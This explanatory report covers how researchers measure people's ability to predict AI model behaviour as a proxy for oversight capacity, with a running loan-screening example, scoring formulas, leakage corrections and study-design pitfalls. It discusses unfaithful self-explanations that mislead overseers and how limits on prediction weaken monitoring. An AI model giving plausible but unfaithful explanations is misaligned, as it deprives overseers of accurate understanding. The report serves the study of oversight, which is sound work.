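# Human prediction of AI model behaviour as a measure of oversight

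## What does it mean to predict a model, and why would an overseer need to?

Human prediction of AI model behaviour means asking people to say what a particular AI model will do, then comparing their answers with what it does. It does not include forecasting how fast AI will advance. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make AI models understandable to people, use prediction tests to check whether an explanation of a model teaches people anything about it. The tests may also be useful for oversight, because people who supervise a model need some idea of how it will behave, and a test is a direct way to find out whether they have one.

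Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and a supervisor is responsible for the results. After watching it decide two hundred applications, she expects it to reject most applicants who have missed a payment, unless their income is high. This rough idea of how the model behaves is her *mental model*. The next applicant has a steady income, two years at the same address and one missed card payment. Before the model runs, she writes down "reject". She is the *predictor*, and the loan model is the *target model*, the one whose behaviour someone is trying to predict. In some experiments, the predictor is a second language model. *Simulatability* is how accurately a predictor can say what a model will output on inputs whose outputs the predictor has not seen. The loan model has high simulatability for the supervisor if her mental model lets her predict its decisions on new applications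 accurately.

The bank's software might also print a reason beside each past decision. If the target model is a language model and wrote the reason itself, the reason is called a *self-explanation*. An experimenter can test whether such reasons help by comparing how accurately the supervisor predicts the model's decisions with and without them.

### Stepping through a model, or guessing its output

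*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gave an early and much stricter definition of simulatability, which required that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once. Given the input and the model's parameters (the numbers fixed by training), the person should be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. A paper scorecard with six lines meets this definition. Lipton argued that a model's size matters more than its type, because a very deep decision tree, or a linear model with too many inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can also meet only part of the definition, since tracing a single path from top to bottom may take moments even when nobody could hold the whole tree in mind. A large language model has billions of parameters, so no person could step through its calculations in reasonable time.

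Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed tests that don't require anyone to work through the model's calculations. *Forward simulation* means predicting a model's output for a new input, as the supervisor did with file 201. In their version, the person gets the input and an explanation and must predict the model's output whether or not it is correct, so "reject" is the right prediction if the model will reject a sound applicant.

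*Counterfactual simulation* starts from an input whose output the predictor already knows. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people say what would have to change to get a different output, such as what would have won the applicant in file 201 her loan. Asking people to invent edits is hard to do at scale, so *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) has the experimenter make the edit and the person predict the result. If the model rejected file 201, for example, the experimenter could delete the missed payment, leave everything else alone, and ask the supervisor whether the model would still reject it. This report uses the term in the second sense, to mean predicting how the output will change, or stay the same, when someone alters a known input.

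*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) gives a formal version for language models. The original input *x* is a context plus a question, and the model's answer is *y* = *M*(*x*). The altered input *x*′ keeps the context but changes the question. The predictor first guesses *M*(*x*′) from *x*, *y* and *x*′, then guesses again with an explanation of *y* added. Everything else stays fixed, so a change in accuracy should come from the explanation.

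People can disagree about how much an explanation lets them infer about a model's other answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" The annotators had an explanation that answered a similar question by comparing two lifespans. Some thought this was enough to predict the model's answer, while others pointed out that the explanation didn't give a lifespan for either animal. The researchers decided that annotators should predict an answer only if the explanation, together with the original question and answer, logically entails one.

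The underlying concern is *faithfulness*, or how far an explanation matches what actually determined the model's output. An explanation can be clear and plausible but unfaithful. Lipton noted that explanations produced after the fact often don't show how a model works, even if they are useful. Suppose the printed reason for rejecting file 201 is "missed payment", but the applicant's postcode decided the outcome. A supervisor who believes the printed reason will wrongly predict that a new postcode would make no difference. That is why *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) treats both kinds of simulation as potentially rigorous tests of faithfulness. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) is more cautious, and says that they bear on faithfulness and intelligibility together. That caution seems right,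 because a predictor may do badly with an explanation that is false or with one that is true but unreadable.

### What there is to predict

The simplest thing to predict is a single output, and how hard this is depends on how many outputs are possible. The loan model has two, so a coin toss is right half the time. A language model drafting the rejection letter has too many possible outputs for any supervisor to predict the wording. Experimenters can narrow the question to whether the model will answer yes or no, or whether it will comply or refuse. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that for generative models this narrowing is only a small loss. People use these models partly because the output is original, and overseers need to predict whether it will be correct, safe or otherwise acceptable.

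Predicting whether a model will be right is different from predicting what it will output. Someone can know that a model botches long multiplication without knowing which wrong number it will give. The pattern of errors matters here, as a thought experiment in the same work shows. Six self-driving systems all score 62.5% overall. One does worse on more winding roads, so a passenger can look at the map and know what to expect. Another has trouble with fog. For two more, the passenger needs to know about both the road and the fog, and for the last two neither fact helps much. A passenger who knows only the average score can't tell how today's trip will go. Predictability also depends on who is predicting, since someone with better information or more time might be able to predict the last two systems.

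A supervisor who can't predict the model's decision on file 201 may still know that it rejects about three files in ten. The frequency of a common behaviour is easier to predict than a single case because individual errors average out. Rare behaviour is harder, since a test of a few thousand queries may never show something that happens once in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each query triggers the unwanted behaviour. The largest of those probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of queries rises, which made it possible to forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times the volume tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) simulates a new model's release by having it write the next reply in old conversations with an earlier model.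 Both methods are statistical and don't need human intuition.

An agent's behaviour over a long task is probably the hardest thing to predict. If the loan model can also order credit reports, write to applicants and chase missing documents, a prediction can go wrong in many more places. A predictor who predicts 95% of individual steps correctly, with independent errors, gets a whole twenty-step sequence right only about 36% of the time.

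The same agent can also behave differently each time it attempts a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task in two sets of agent tasks. Agents that solved a task in one run often failed it in another. They chose similar kinds of action from run to run but in varying order, so an overseer might correctly predict which tools an agent will use but not the order in which it will use them.

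Length itself seems to make this worse. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits models' errors into a consistent part (bias) and a part that varies between attempts (variance). The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance, even among attempts at the same question. A predictor can learn a consistent error after seeing it a few times, but variance limits how accurate she can be. If the model approves a certain file in 70% of runs, the best possible prediction for that file is wrong 30% of the time. Because the finding concerns the share of error, a model can make fewer errors in total while a larger share of those that remain are erratic. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, older than the newest that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

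### Why an overseer would want to predict

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system. It consists of monitoring and intervening. To monitor, people must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an available action that would help. *Oversight capacity* is the ability of those responsible for a model to notice unacceptable behaviour in time and act on it.

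Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They use "control" for operational measures before or during a system's use, and "oversight" mainly for governance and review afterwards. Oversight capacity as defined here covers some of each. They regard the ability to detect failures as the one indispensable requirement for oversight, and they think it depends on understanding the system, including how it responds to different kinds of change. Counterfactual simulation tests something very close to this last kind of understanding.

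The supervisor needs to predict the model because she can't reread every file. Testing beforehand won't solve this, because, as Doshi-Velez and Kim observe, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail. She has to choose where to look, using her mental model of the AI, meaning her beliefs about where it goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, represent this kind of mental model as a function that gives "true" for each input the person trusts the AI to get right and "false" for the rest.

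Those beliefs determine, first, what she delegates. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, show how a better model can do worse because of them. Imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, while a user impressed by the second gives it all kinds of mathematics, including single-variable calculus, so the second model makes more mistakes on the work it is given.

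An overseer also uses her beliefs about the model to decide where to check its work. Bansal and colleagues built a game that isolates the value of these beliefs. An AI adviser is right 80% of the time. Accepting good advice earns the player 4 cents, accepting bad advice costs 16, and working out the answer independently earns nothing. Always accepting averages zero (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16), and so does never accepting. A player who knew exactly when the adviser would err could average 3.2 cents a round. Players can profit on average only by predicting when the adviser will err, because the designers set the payoffs that way.

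The same researchers describe how such knowledge can become outdated. Over a year, a doctor learns to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a 98% accurate system that makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the system on the group where its errors now occur.

Predicting a model also helps an overseer decide when to step in. In a common arrangement, an agent proposes one action at a time and a person approves, changes or overrides it. It is easy to approve a flight search or a request for a credit report, but hard to know where the sequence leads. *From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes that the agent show several possible courses of action, with their risks and trade-offs, before it commits to any. This would help only as far as the previews match what the agent goes on to do, which is the faithfulness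 problem again. An overseer can also use predictions to choose which decisions to review, such as a rejection where they expected an approval.

The overall claim is that an overseer who can anticipate a model's behaviour knows what to delegate, where to check and when to intervene. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* goes further and treats predictability as a precondition of control. It also concludes that a system that fails often can still be useful if people know the conditions under which it works.

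A supervisor who can predict a model also needs good judgement and the authority to act. She might predict every rejection correctly and see nothing wrong with any of them, perhaps because she shares the model's prejudice about certain postcodes. Or she might see the problem but lack the power to stop it.

### Predicting and checking

An overseer might also manage without much foresight by inspecting the output once it exists. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls a prediction anticipative if it is made before the system runs, and reactive if it is made after the output exists but before anyone uses it. Most people would call the second kind checking. It is generally easier because the checker can see the output.

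Predicting a decision and checking it require different knowledge. The supervisor needs to know the model to predict its decision on file 201, but to check that decision she needs to know the bank's lending policy and whether this applicant meets it. Either can be possible without the other. Perhaps nobody can predict how a model will fill in a large sudoku, yet anyone can check the finished grid. Conversely, the supervisor may be sure that the model will reject every applicant with a short credit history but be unable to tell which of them would have repaid, because the bank never lends to them.

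Checking a model's output comes too late if the output is an action that nobody can undo. Manheim and Homewood point out that a bank can reverse some fraudulent payments, whereas some automated systems act too fast for a person to intervene. They add that live review of a model's changes to complex software may be of little use, because often even the software's developers don't understand what a change will do. In such cases, any protection people can offer has to come from deciding beforehand what the model may do and under what conditions, which depends on predicting how it will behave.

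A prediction test is fairly easy to run, since it needs only a target model, some inputs and people willing to guess. Oversight capacity is much harder to measure, partly because the failures that matter most may be rare and nobody wants to wait for them to happen. It would therefore be convenient to use the test score as a proxy for oversight capacity. If the supervisor correctly predicts ninety of the next hundred decisions, can the bank infer anything about whether she would catch the one that should never have gone out?

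## How is a prediction test scored, and what can make the score misleading?

If the supervisor correctly predicts 90 of the loan model's 100 decisions, she could know the model well or hardly at all. She could get the same score by writing "reject" on every file if the model rejected nine applicants in ten, or by knowing the bank's lending policy if the model nearly always followed it. Her score is therefore usually compared with the *baseline accuracy*, which is what she (or someone like her) scores without the explanation or other aid being tested.

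### Two rounds or two groups

The standard design tests the same people twice. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants first studied 16 inputs, each with the correct answer and the model's output. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs without looking back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, then predicted the same test inputs again. The counterfactual test had no study phase. In both rounds, participants saw the altered input beside the original input, its correct answer and the model's output for it. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of that output.

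The alternative is to randomly assign people to two groups and give only one group the aid. Each person answers only once, so repetition can't improve their predictions. But people differ a lot in how well they predict, and one group may happen to contain more of the good predictors. A two-round test avoids this problem by comparing each person's scores across the rounds.

Researchers can also use either design when the predictor is a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses separate predictors, training one with explanations and another without them, then subtracting one accuracy from the other. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores a single predictor with and without the explanation. This is easier with a language model than with a person, because the previous query does not affect the model's response to a fresh one.

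### Accuracy, gain and normalized gain

The simplest measure of an aid's effect is the *simulatability gain*:

simulatability gain = accuracy with the aid − baseline accuracy

Ten points are easier to gain from a baseline of 60% than from one of 88%. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, and call the result *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

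NSG = (accuracy with the aid − baseline accuracy) ÷ (1 − baseline accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor predicts 60% of the loan model's decisions correctly without the printed reasons and 70% with them. She gained 10 points out of a possible 40, so the NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 25%. The reasons removed a quarter of her errors. A rise from 90% to 92.5% would also give an NSG of 25%.

An NSG of 1 means the aid made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. Scores cannot exceed 1, but they can fall below −1, because the same drop in accuracy produces a more negative score when accuracy without the aid was higher. A fall from 90% to 80% gives −1, while a fall from 60% to 50% gives only −0.25.

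Both measures are also net figures. A gain of 10 points on a hundred files could mean that the reasons corrected ten predictions and made none wrong, or corrected twenty-five and made fifteen wrong. The second result should worry the bank much more. Mayne and colleagues partly address this by also counting the explanations that leave all five of their predictors wrong.

### Predictions stated as probabilities

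So far the supervisor has had to write "reject" or "approve". She could instead write "80% likely to reject" to show the bank how sure she is. There are two common ways to score such answers, and in both, a lower score is better.

The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened. If *p* is the probability the predictor gave to "reject", and *o* is 1 when the model rejects and 0 when it approves, the score for one file is (*p* − *o*)². The *logarithmic score* is −ln(*r*), where *r* is the probability she gave to the output that occurred. An experimenter averages either score over all the files.

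| Stated chance of "reject" | Brier, model rejects | Brier, model approves | Logarithmic, model rejects | Logarithmic, model approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The Brier score and the logarithmic score differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score for one file can't exceed 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a single prediction of 0% for something that then happens makes the average infinite. That severity may suit a setting where false certainty is dangerous, but it also lets one careless answer dominate the average in a small study.

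With either score, the supervisor does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If she states probability *p* and the model rejects a file with true probability *q*, her expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on her answer, so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *q*.

A probability score can get worse even when accuracy improves, because it also penalises overconfidence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict a language model's yes-or-no answers, first without and then with its self-explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The scale doesn't translate into probabilities, but suppose people had stated 70% for every prediction in the first round and 90%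 in the second. Their average Brier score would have worsened from 0.24 to 0.30, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when an explanation reveals the answer to the test question, so the score rises without any understanding of the model. For example, if the printed reason on a file reads "declined because of a missed payment" and the test asks what the model decided on that file, people can read the answer from the explanation. Hase and Bansal found that three earlier studies had used the same inputs for explanation and for testing. LIME, a popular explanation tool they examined, displays the model's predicted probability.

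The cleanest remedy is to test people on inputs other than the explained ones. Hase and Bansal did this, and so did *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, which tests only on altered questions. Sometimes, though, a researcher wants to know about an explanation of the very decision it accompanies. For that case Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction that needs three predictions for each case:

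1. from the input alone
2. from the input and the explanation together
3. from the explanation alone

If the third prediction is correct, the explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then sort the cases into a leaking group and a non-leaking group, compute the gain within each, and take the plain average of the two. Writing *a* for correctness with the input alone and *b* for correctness with both (1 if right, 0 if wrong):

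LAS₀ = average of (*b* − *a*) over the non-leaking cases

LAS₁ = average of (*b* − *a*) over the leaking cases

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) ÷ 2

Suppose a supervisor predicts a model's decisions on 100 loan files, and in 80 of them the model's reason leaks the decision, meaning it gives the decision away. Seeing the reasons raises her accuracy from 60% to 95% on those 80 files and lowers it from 60% to 55% on the other 20. Her overall accuracy rises by 27 points, all because of the files with leaking reasons. The leakage-adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (35 − 5) ÷ 2, or 15 points.

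The two groups get equal weight because leaking explanations are so common. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. A good reason for a decision will often imply the decision, so they don't regard leakage as a fault in itself. They want to know whether the explanation contributes anything more, and often it doesn't. One method of generating explanations let the predictor reach almost 94% accuracy on the sentence task, but its adjusted score was about −16 points because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the predictor.

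The correction also has weaknesses. When 97% of explanations leak, the other thirty cases in a thousand carry half the weight, so a few cases can change the result considerably. When there are only two possible outputs, a predictor that sees only an uninformative explanation will still guess correctly half the time, and the procedure will then label that explanation as leaking. The score also depends on the predictor. On the sentence task, the adjusted score for human explanations was 4.3 points with one language model as predictor and −1.1 with another. Three of the researchers also made the predictions themselves on 600 cases, and their judgements of leakage correlated only moderately with the model's (0.53). The correlation for the adjusted scores of individual cases was weaker, at 0.29.

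Using different test inputs doesn't always prevent leakage. Some experimenters hide the names of the possible outputs, so predictors must learn from examples what "Class 0" means. An explanation that mentions surgeons may then reveal that Class 0 is "surgeon" without revealing anything else about the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, built a dummy explanation that revealed only the class names, and it beat every real method they tested. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden names. If a real explanation can't beat the dummy, there is little evidence that it taught predictors anything about the model.

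### Predicting the truth instead of the model

If a model is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person who knows the subject perfectly but has never seen the model will predict 80% of its answers correctly by always choosing the right answer. An explanation that teaches people about the subject could therefore raise their prediction scores without teaching them about the model.

Hase and Bansal addressed this by balancing the test. Their two models were right about 81% and 83% of the time, but the researchers chose inputs so that correct and incorrect outputs appeared equally often for each of the two possible answers. Someone who always predicts the correct answer then scores 50%, the same as chance. They balanced the counterfactual test in a similar way. Each alteration had a 50% chance of leaving the output unchanged, so always answering "no change" would do no better than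 chance either. They told participants about the balancing and checked that they understood it.

Balancing a test so that the model is right in half the cases can change which supervisor scores higher. Suppose one supervisor always predicts the correct decision, while another predicts 90% of the model's correct decisions and 30% of its errors. On a balanced test they score 50% and 60%. On the bank's ordinary files, where the model is right 80% of the time, they score 80% and 78%, even though only the second supervisor predicts any of the model's errors. For oversight, it would be best to report accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs. A reader who knows how often the model is right can work out either total from those two numbers.

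Balancing also doesn't remove every advantage of knowing the subject. A sarcastic film review may fool both the model and the person, who then predicts the model's error by making the same one. Poché and colleagues found that language models that knew only the target model's task and possible outputs still scored above 70% when predicting its answers on several balanced datasets. To score that high, they must have made at least 40% of the target model's mistakes themselves. A balanced test therefore still needs a measured baseline instead of an assumed one of 50%.

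### Practice between the rounds

In a two-round test, practice can raise scores in the second round, because people already know how the screen works and have had time to think about the hard cases. They may also be tired or bored, which would lower their scores.

Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between rounds to the explanations, because nothing else in the materials changed. This seems too strong for their forward test, since participants reread the 16 study examples before answering the same questions again, and rereading alone could help. Every participant received some kind of explanation, so no group repeated the test without one.

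The most direct way to separate the effect of explanations from the effect of answering a second time is to include a group that answers twice without explanations. If accuracy rises from 62% to 65% in that group, and from 62% to 68% among people who receive explanations, the estimated effect of the explanations is 3 points, not 6. The repeat group should also reread the study examples, so that both groups spend similar time on them. In a counterfactual test, where each explanation belongs to one input, the experimenter can instead mix questions with and without explanations in random order, and swap which questions have explanations from one participant to the next.

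A group that did unusually badly in the first round through bad luck will probably do better in the second whatever happens in between, and this improvement can be mistaken for the effect of practice. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups that had started above average or very close to it, so bad luck in the first round probably doesn't explain those gains.

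### Little room to improve

An aid such as an explanation can't improve predictions much when people already predict well. Hong and Roth saw this with altered questions that were close to paraphrases of the original. Participants guessed that the model would give the same answer again, and they were usually right. The explanation led to the same guess, so it didn't improve their predictions.

NSG is meant to make such cases comparable with harder ones, but it amplifies noise when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 95%, one changed answer in a hundred moves the NSG by 20 points. Hong and Roth's figures show how much the choice of measure can matter. When they altered a quantity word, such as changing "all" to "some", accuracy went from 82% to 84%. When they changed an assumption behind the question, it went from 36% to 40%. Questions with a changed assumption had the larger gain (4 points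 against 2), but those with a changed quantity word had the larger NSG (11% against 6%). With a hundred questions of each kind, however, these gains amount to only four answers and two, so neither ranking means much.

Researchers should leave room for improvement by trying the questions on other people first and dropping those that nearly everyone gets right. They should also report the baseline along with the gain and the NSG. The gain depends on who makes the predictions as well as on the explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that stronger predictors had higher baselines and gained less. In *Would this change your answer?*, explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors and hurt strong ones. A gain measured with novices may therefore not hold for a bank's most experienced staff.

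### Altered questions that test something else

The result of a counterfactual simulation test depends on who alters the question and how. In one worked example from the prompts for *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the model is asked whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. It answers no, explaining that the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The explanation gives the method (compare the weights) and the weight of the pea, but not the weight of a dollar bill.

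Mayne and colleagues argue that altered inputs far from the original test a person's world knowledge more than they test the explanation. In their example, the explanation covers how the model compared the weights of a bird and a pea, but the person must predict its answer to a question about a banknote. To do that, she must know that a banknote weighs about a gram and assume that the model has learned this too. She may fail even if the explanation was accurate, and if she succeeds, it is partly because of what she knows about banknotes.

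Mayne and colleagues address this by taking the altered inputs from real records that differ from the original in at most two features. For the loan model, the altered input might be another real applicant with the same income and address history but no missed payment. Using real records also avoids the nonsensical cases that automatic editing can create, such as medically inconsistent patients. Altering only one feature at a time would be safer in one respect, but Mayne and colleagues warn that it can't show whether an explanation captures how features work in combination, as when a missed payment matters only if the applicant's income is low.

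*Do Models Explain Themselves?* leaves questions out of the accuracy score when annotators can't infer an answer from the explanation. Annotators predict only what the explanation entails, though they may fill gaps in it with ordinary human knowledge. They could infer an answer to only about half to three-fifths of the automatically written questions about general facts. Leaving out the rest is fair to explanations that don't claim to cover everything, but it can give a high score to one that covers almost nothing. An explanation that applies to one case in fifty, and is right about that one, would have perfect accuracy. To guard against this, the study separately measures how varied the answerable questions are. Hase and Bansal instead made people predict every output.

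Even when the questions are reasonable, the way they are altered can change the result. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people gained 6 points when background facts were added to the question, but lost 2 when GPT-3.5 wrote the questions. In one of their examples, the added background turns "Is this animal a good pet?" into a question about a large wild tiger, and people can guess the model's answer to that without understanding the model. A study that uses only one kind of alteration can't show whether its finding applies to explanations in general or only to that kind of question.

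### A model that doesn't always give the same answer

If a model's output varies randomly between runs, even a predictor who knows everything about the model cannot expect to be right every time. The highest accuracy any predictor can expect is the share of runs that give the most common output, averaged over all test inputs.

Suppose half the bank's files get the same decision every time they are run, while each of the others gets one decision 70% of the time and the opposite decision 30% of the time. The ceiling on prediction accuracy is then 85%. With a baseline of 60%, a perfect explanation could add only 25 points, for an NSG of 62.5%. A supervisor who gains 10 points has an ordinary NSG of 25%, but she has achieved 40% of the possible gain.

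Experimenters can estimate the highest score that a model's randomness allows by running the model several times on each test input. Mayne and colleagues did this for two models and found maximum NSGs of 78% and 91%, well above the roughly 35% they measured for both. Randomness therefore explained only part of the shortfall. Asking for probabilities also helps, because a supervisor who correctly says "70% approve" no longer gets the same low score as someone who has misunderstood the model.

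An experimenter could also lower the setting that controls the model's randomness. This makes the model's answers vary less during the test, but if the bank runs the model at a higher setting, the tested version isn't quite the system that the supervisor oversees.

### Asking people whether the explanation helped

People's ratings of an explanation seem to have little to do with how well it helps them predict the model, though ratings are much easier to collect than prediction test results. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people's ratings predicted whether they would get the next prediction right. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the correlation between how plausible people found an explanation and how accurately it let them predict the model was about 0.02. Noisy ratings can't account for this, because different people's ratings of the same explanation correlated at nearly 0.4.

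Hase and colleagues found that the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. This makes sense, since an explanation that plainly supports the decision reads well, and a person looking at a single decision has no chance to notice that the explanation wouldn't help predict the next one.

Persuasive detail can even make predictions worse. Some of Hong and Roth's participants predicted correctly in the first round, then switched to a wrong prediction after reading a plausible explanation whose details were irrelevant to the new question. Those people might well have rated the explanation as helpful. Ratings can measure whether people like an explanation or would read it, but only predictions can test whether they learned from it how the model behaves.

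### Too few answers

Many prediction studies are too small to detect the effects they are looking for. Suppose people predict 62% of outputs correctly without an explanation, and an explanation really raises this to 67%. A standard formula gives the number of answers that each of two separate groups must supply:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing an effect that isn't there to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is. Putting in the numbers:

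*n* = 7.85 × (0.2356 + 0.2211) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,430

So the study needs about 1,400 independent answers per condition. This number depends most on the size of the effect, which is squared in the calculation, so halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed.

Hase and Bansal's participants had a baseline accuracy of about 63% on film reviews, close to the baseline in this example. The researchers collected between 179 and 320 responses for each combination of explanation method and data type. With 200 independent answers in each of two groups, a study could reliably detect a rise only if it was about 13 points or more. Hase and Bansal's margins of error were mostly around 9 or 10 points in either direction, so they advise caution. Hong and Roth measured a 2-point rise over 700 questions. Detecting a true rise of that size with separate groups would take about 9,200 answers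 per condition, and they acknowledge that their study had little power to detect small effects.

Answers from the same person are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the model will misunderstand it repeatedly. Thirty-two answers from one person therefore give an experimenter less information than one answer each from thirty-two people. If even 5% of the variation in answers comes from differences between people, and each person answers 32 questions, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1 + 31 × 0.05, or 2.55. Each condition then needs about 3,700 answers, from roughly 115 people. Hase and Bansal collected responses from 32 students and allowed for the dependence between answers by treating both people and questions as samples when they calculated their margins of error.

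The two-round design recovers some of the loss. When the same person answers the same question twice, only the answers that change show the aid's effect. If the explanation corrects 10% of answers and spoils 5%, accuracy again rises by 5 points, and about 470 pairs of answers are enough to detect the rise, before allowing for several pairs coming from the same person. This is a strong reason to use two rounds despite the effect of practice and to control for that effect with a repeat group, although the group requires more participants.

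Studies that compare many methods need even more data. If ten independent comparisons each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 40%. A single positive result among ten is therefore weak evidence. A null result from a small study is also weak evidence that explanations are useless.

### A checklist for judging a study

- What did comparable people score on the same inputs without the aid?
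- Could someone have given the right answer by reading the explanation alone?
- How accurate were the predictions on the model's errors, taken separately from its correct outputs?
- If people answered twice, did anyone answer twice without the aid?
- Who altered the questions, how far are they from the originals, and could participants skip any?
- How often does the model change its own answer when someone runs it again?
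- Does the claim that an explanation "helps" come from predictions or from ratings?
- How many people took part, and would the margin of error hide an effect large enough to matter?

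## How well do people predict AI systems without help?

Most people who use or supervise an AI model have no tool to explain its behaviour, so it is useful to know how accurately people predict without one. In experiments so far, this baseline accuracy ranges from about 50%, no better than chance, to well over 80%. The system's complexity explains little of that range. Whether the system behaves as a person would in its place seems to matter more, probably because people predict its behaviour by imagining what a person would do.

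### Will the spaceship land?

*Human control redressed* (Kandul, Micheli and colleagues, 2023) compared how well people predict an AI and a person playing the same video game. In the game, lunar lander, the player fires a spaceship's engines to bring it down between two flags. The 119 students in the study first played 30 rounds each, and most never landed once. They then watched recordings of 20 landing attempts by an AI and 20 by a human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the students predicted whether the ship would land safely. They could earn money for correct predictions but got no feedback between recordings.

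The AI was a standard neural network that had learned the game by trial and error. Such a network normally flies far better than a person, so the researchers matched the two pilots so that each landed successfully 60% of the time. Students who knew which pilot was flying predicted 69.8% of the human's successes and 65.9% of the human's failures correctly, compared with 61.6% of the AI's successes and 54.2% of its failures.

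A second group of students didn't know which pilot was flying, and the gap was nearly as large for them, so the label "AI" can't have caused it. Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to flying style. People usually try to steady the ship over the middle and then descend. The AI tended to come down outside the flags and slide along the ground into the space between them, which may well have looked like a failing landing.

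Students predicted about 59% of the AI's landings correctly. That is better than a coin toss, but slightly below the 60% they would have scored by answering "success" every time. For oversight, the most worrying figure is probably the 54.2% for failures, because an overseer's job is to catch them.

The students also didn't notice that the AI was harder to predict. When they estimated how many of their 20 predictions were right for each pilot, they gave about the same number for both. Their estimates were close to the truth for the AI and slightly too low for the human, so they weren't generally overconfident about the AI. The better players were overconfident, though. For each 10-point increase in a student's own landing rate, their estimate of their prediction accuracy rose by about 2 points, but their real accuracy didn't change. If that holds elsewhere, training the bank's supervisor to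 assess loans herself could make her surer of her predictions about the loan model without making them better. The evidence is thin, however, because so few students could land at all.

The experiment compared one AI with one human operator, and the AI flew in an odd style. An AI that flew like a person might have been as easy to predict as the human operator. Students who saw how each flight ended might also have soon learned to expect the slide.

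### What would the AI choose for you?

Many decisions that people hand to AI models have no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) examines how well people predict a model's choices in such decisions. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions about risk, waiting, generosity and strategy, with real money at stake. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when making the same decisions for a busy user. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of its actual average. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model among the best available at the time.

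| Decision | People's own average | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 |
| The same, but the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. GPT-4o hardly ever cooperated, but people expected it to cooperate about half the time.

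He and colleagues call this error *anthropomorphic projection*, meaning that people expect the AI to choose more like a typical person than it does. They measure it for each decision like this:

relative accuracy = 1 − (distance from prediction to AI's choice) ÷ (distance from prediction to AI's choice + distance from prediction to people's own choice)

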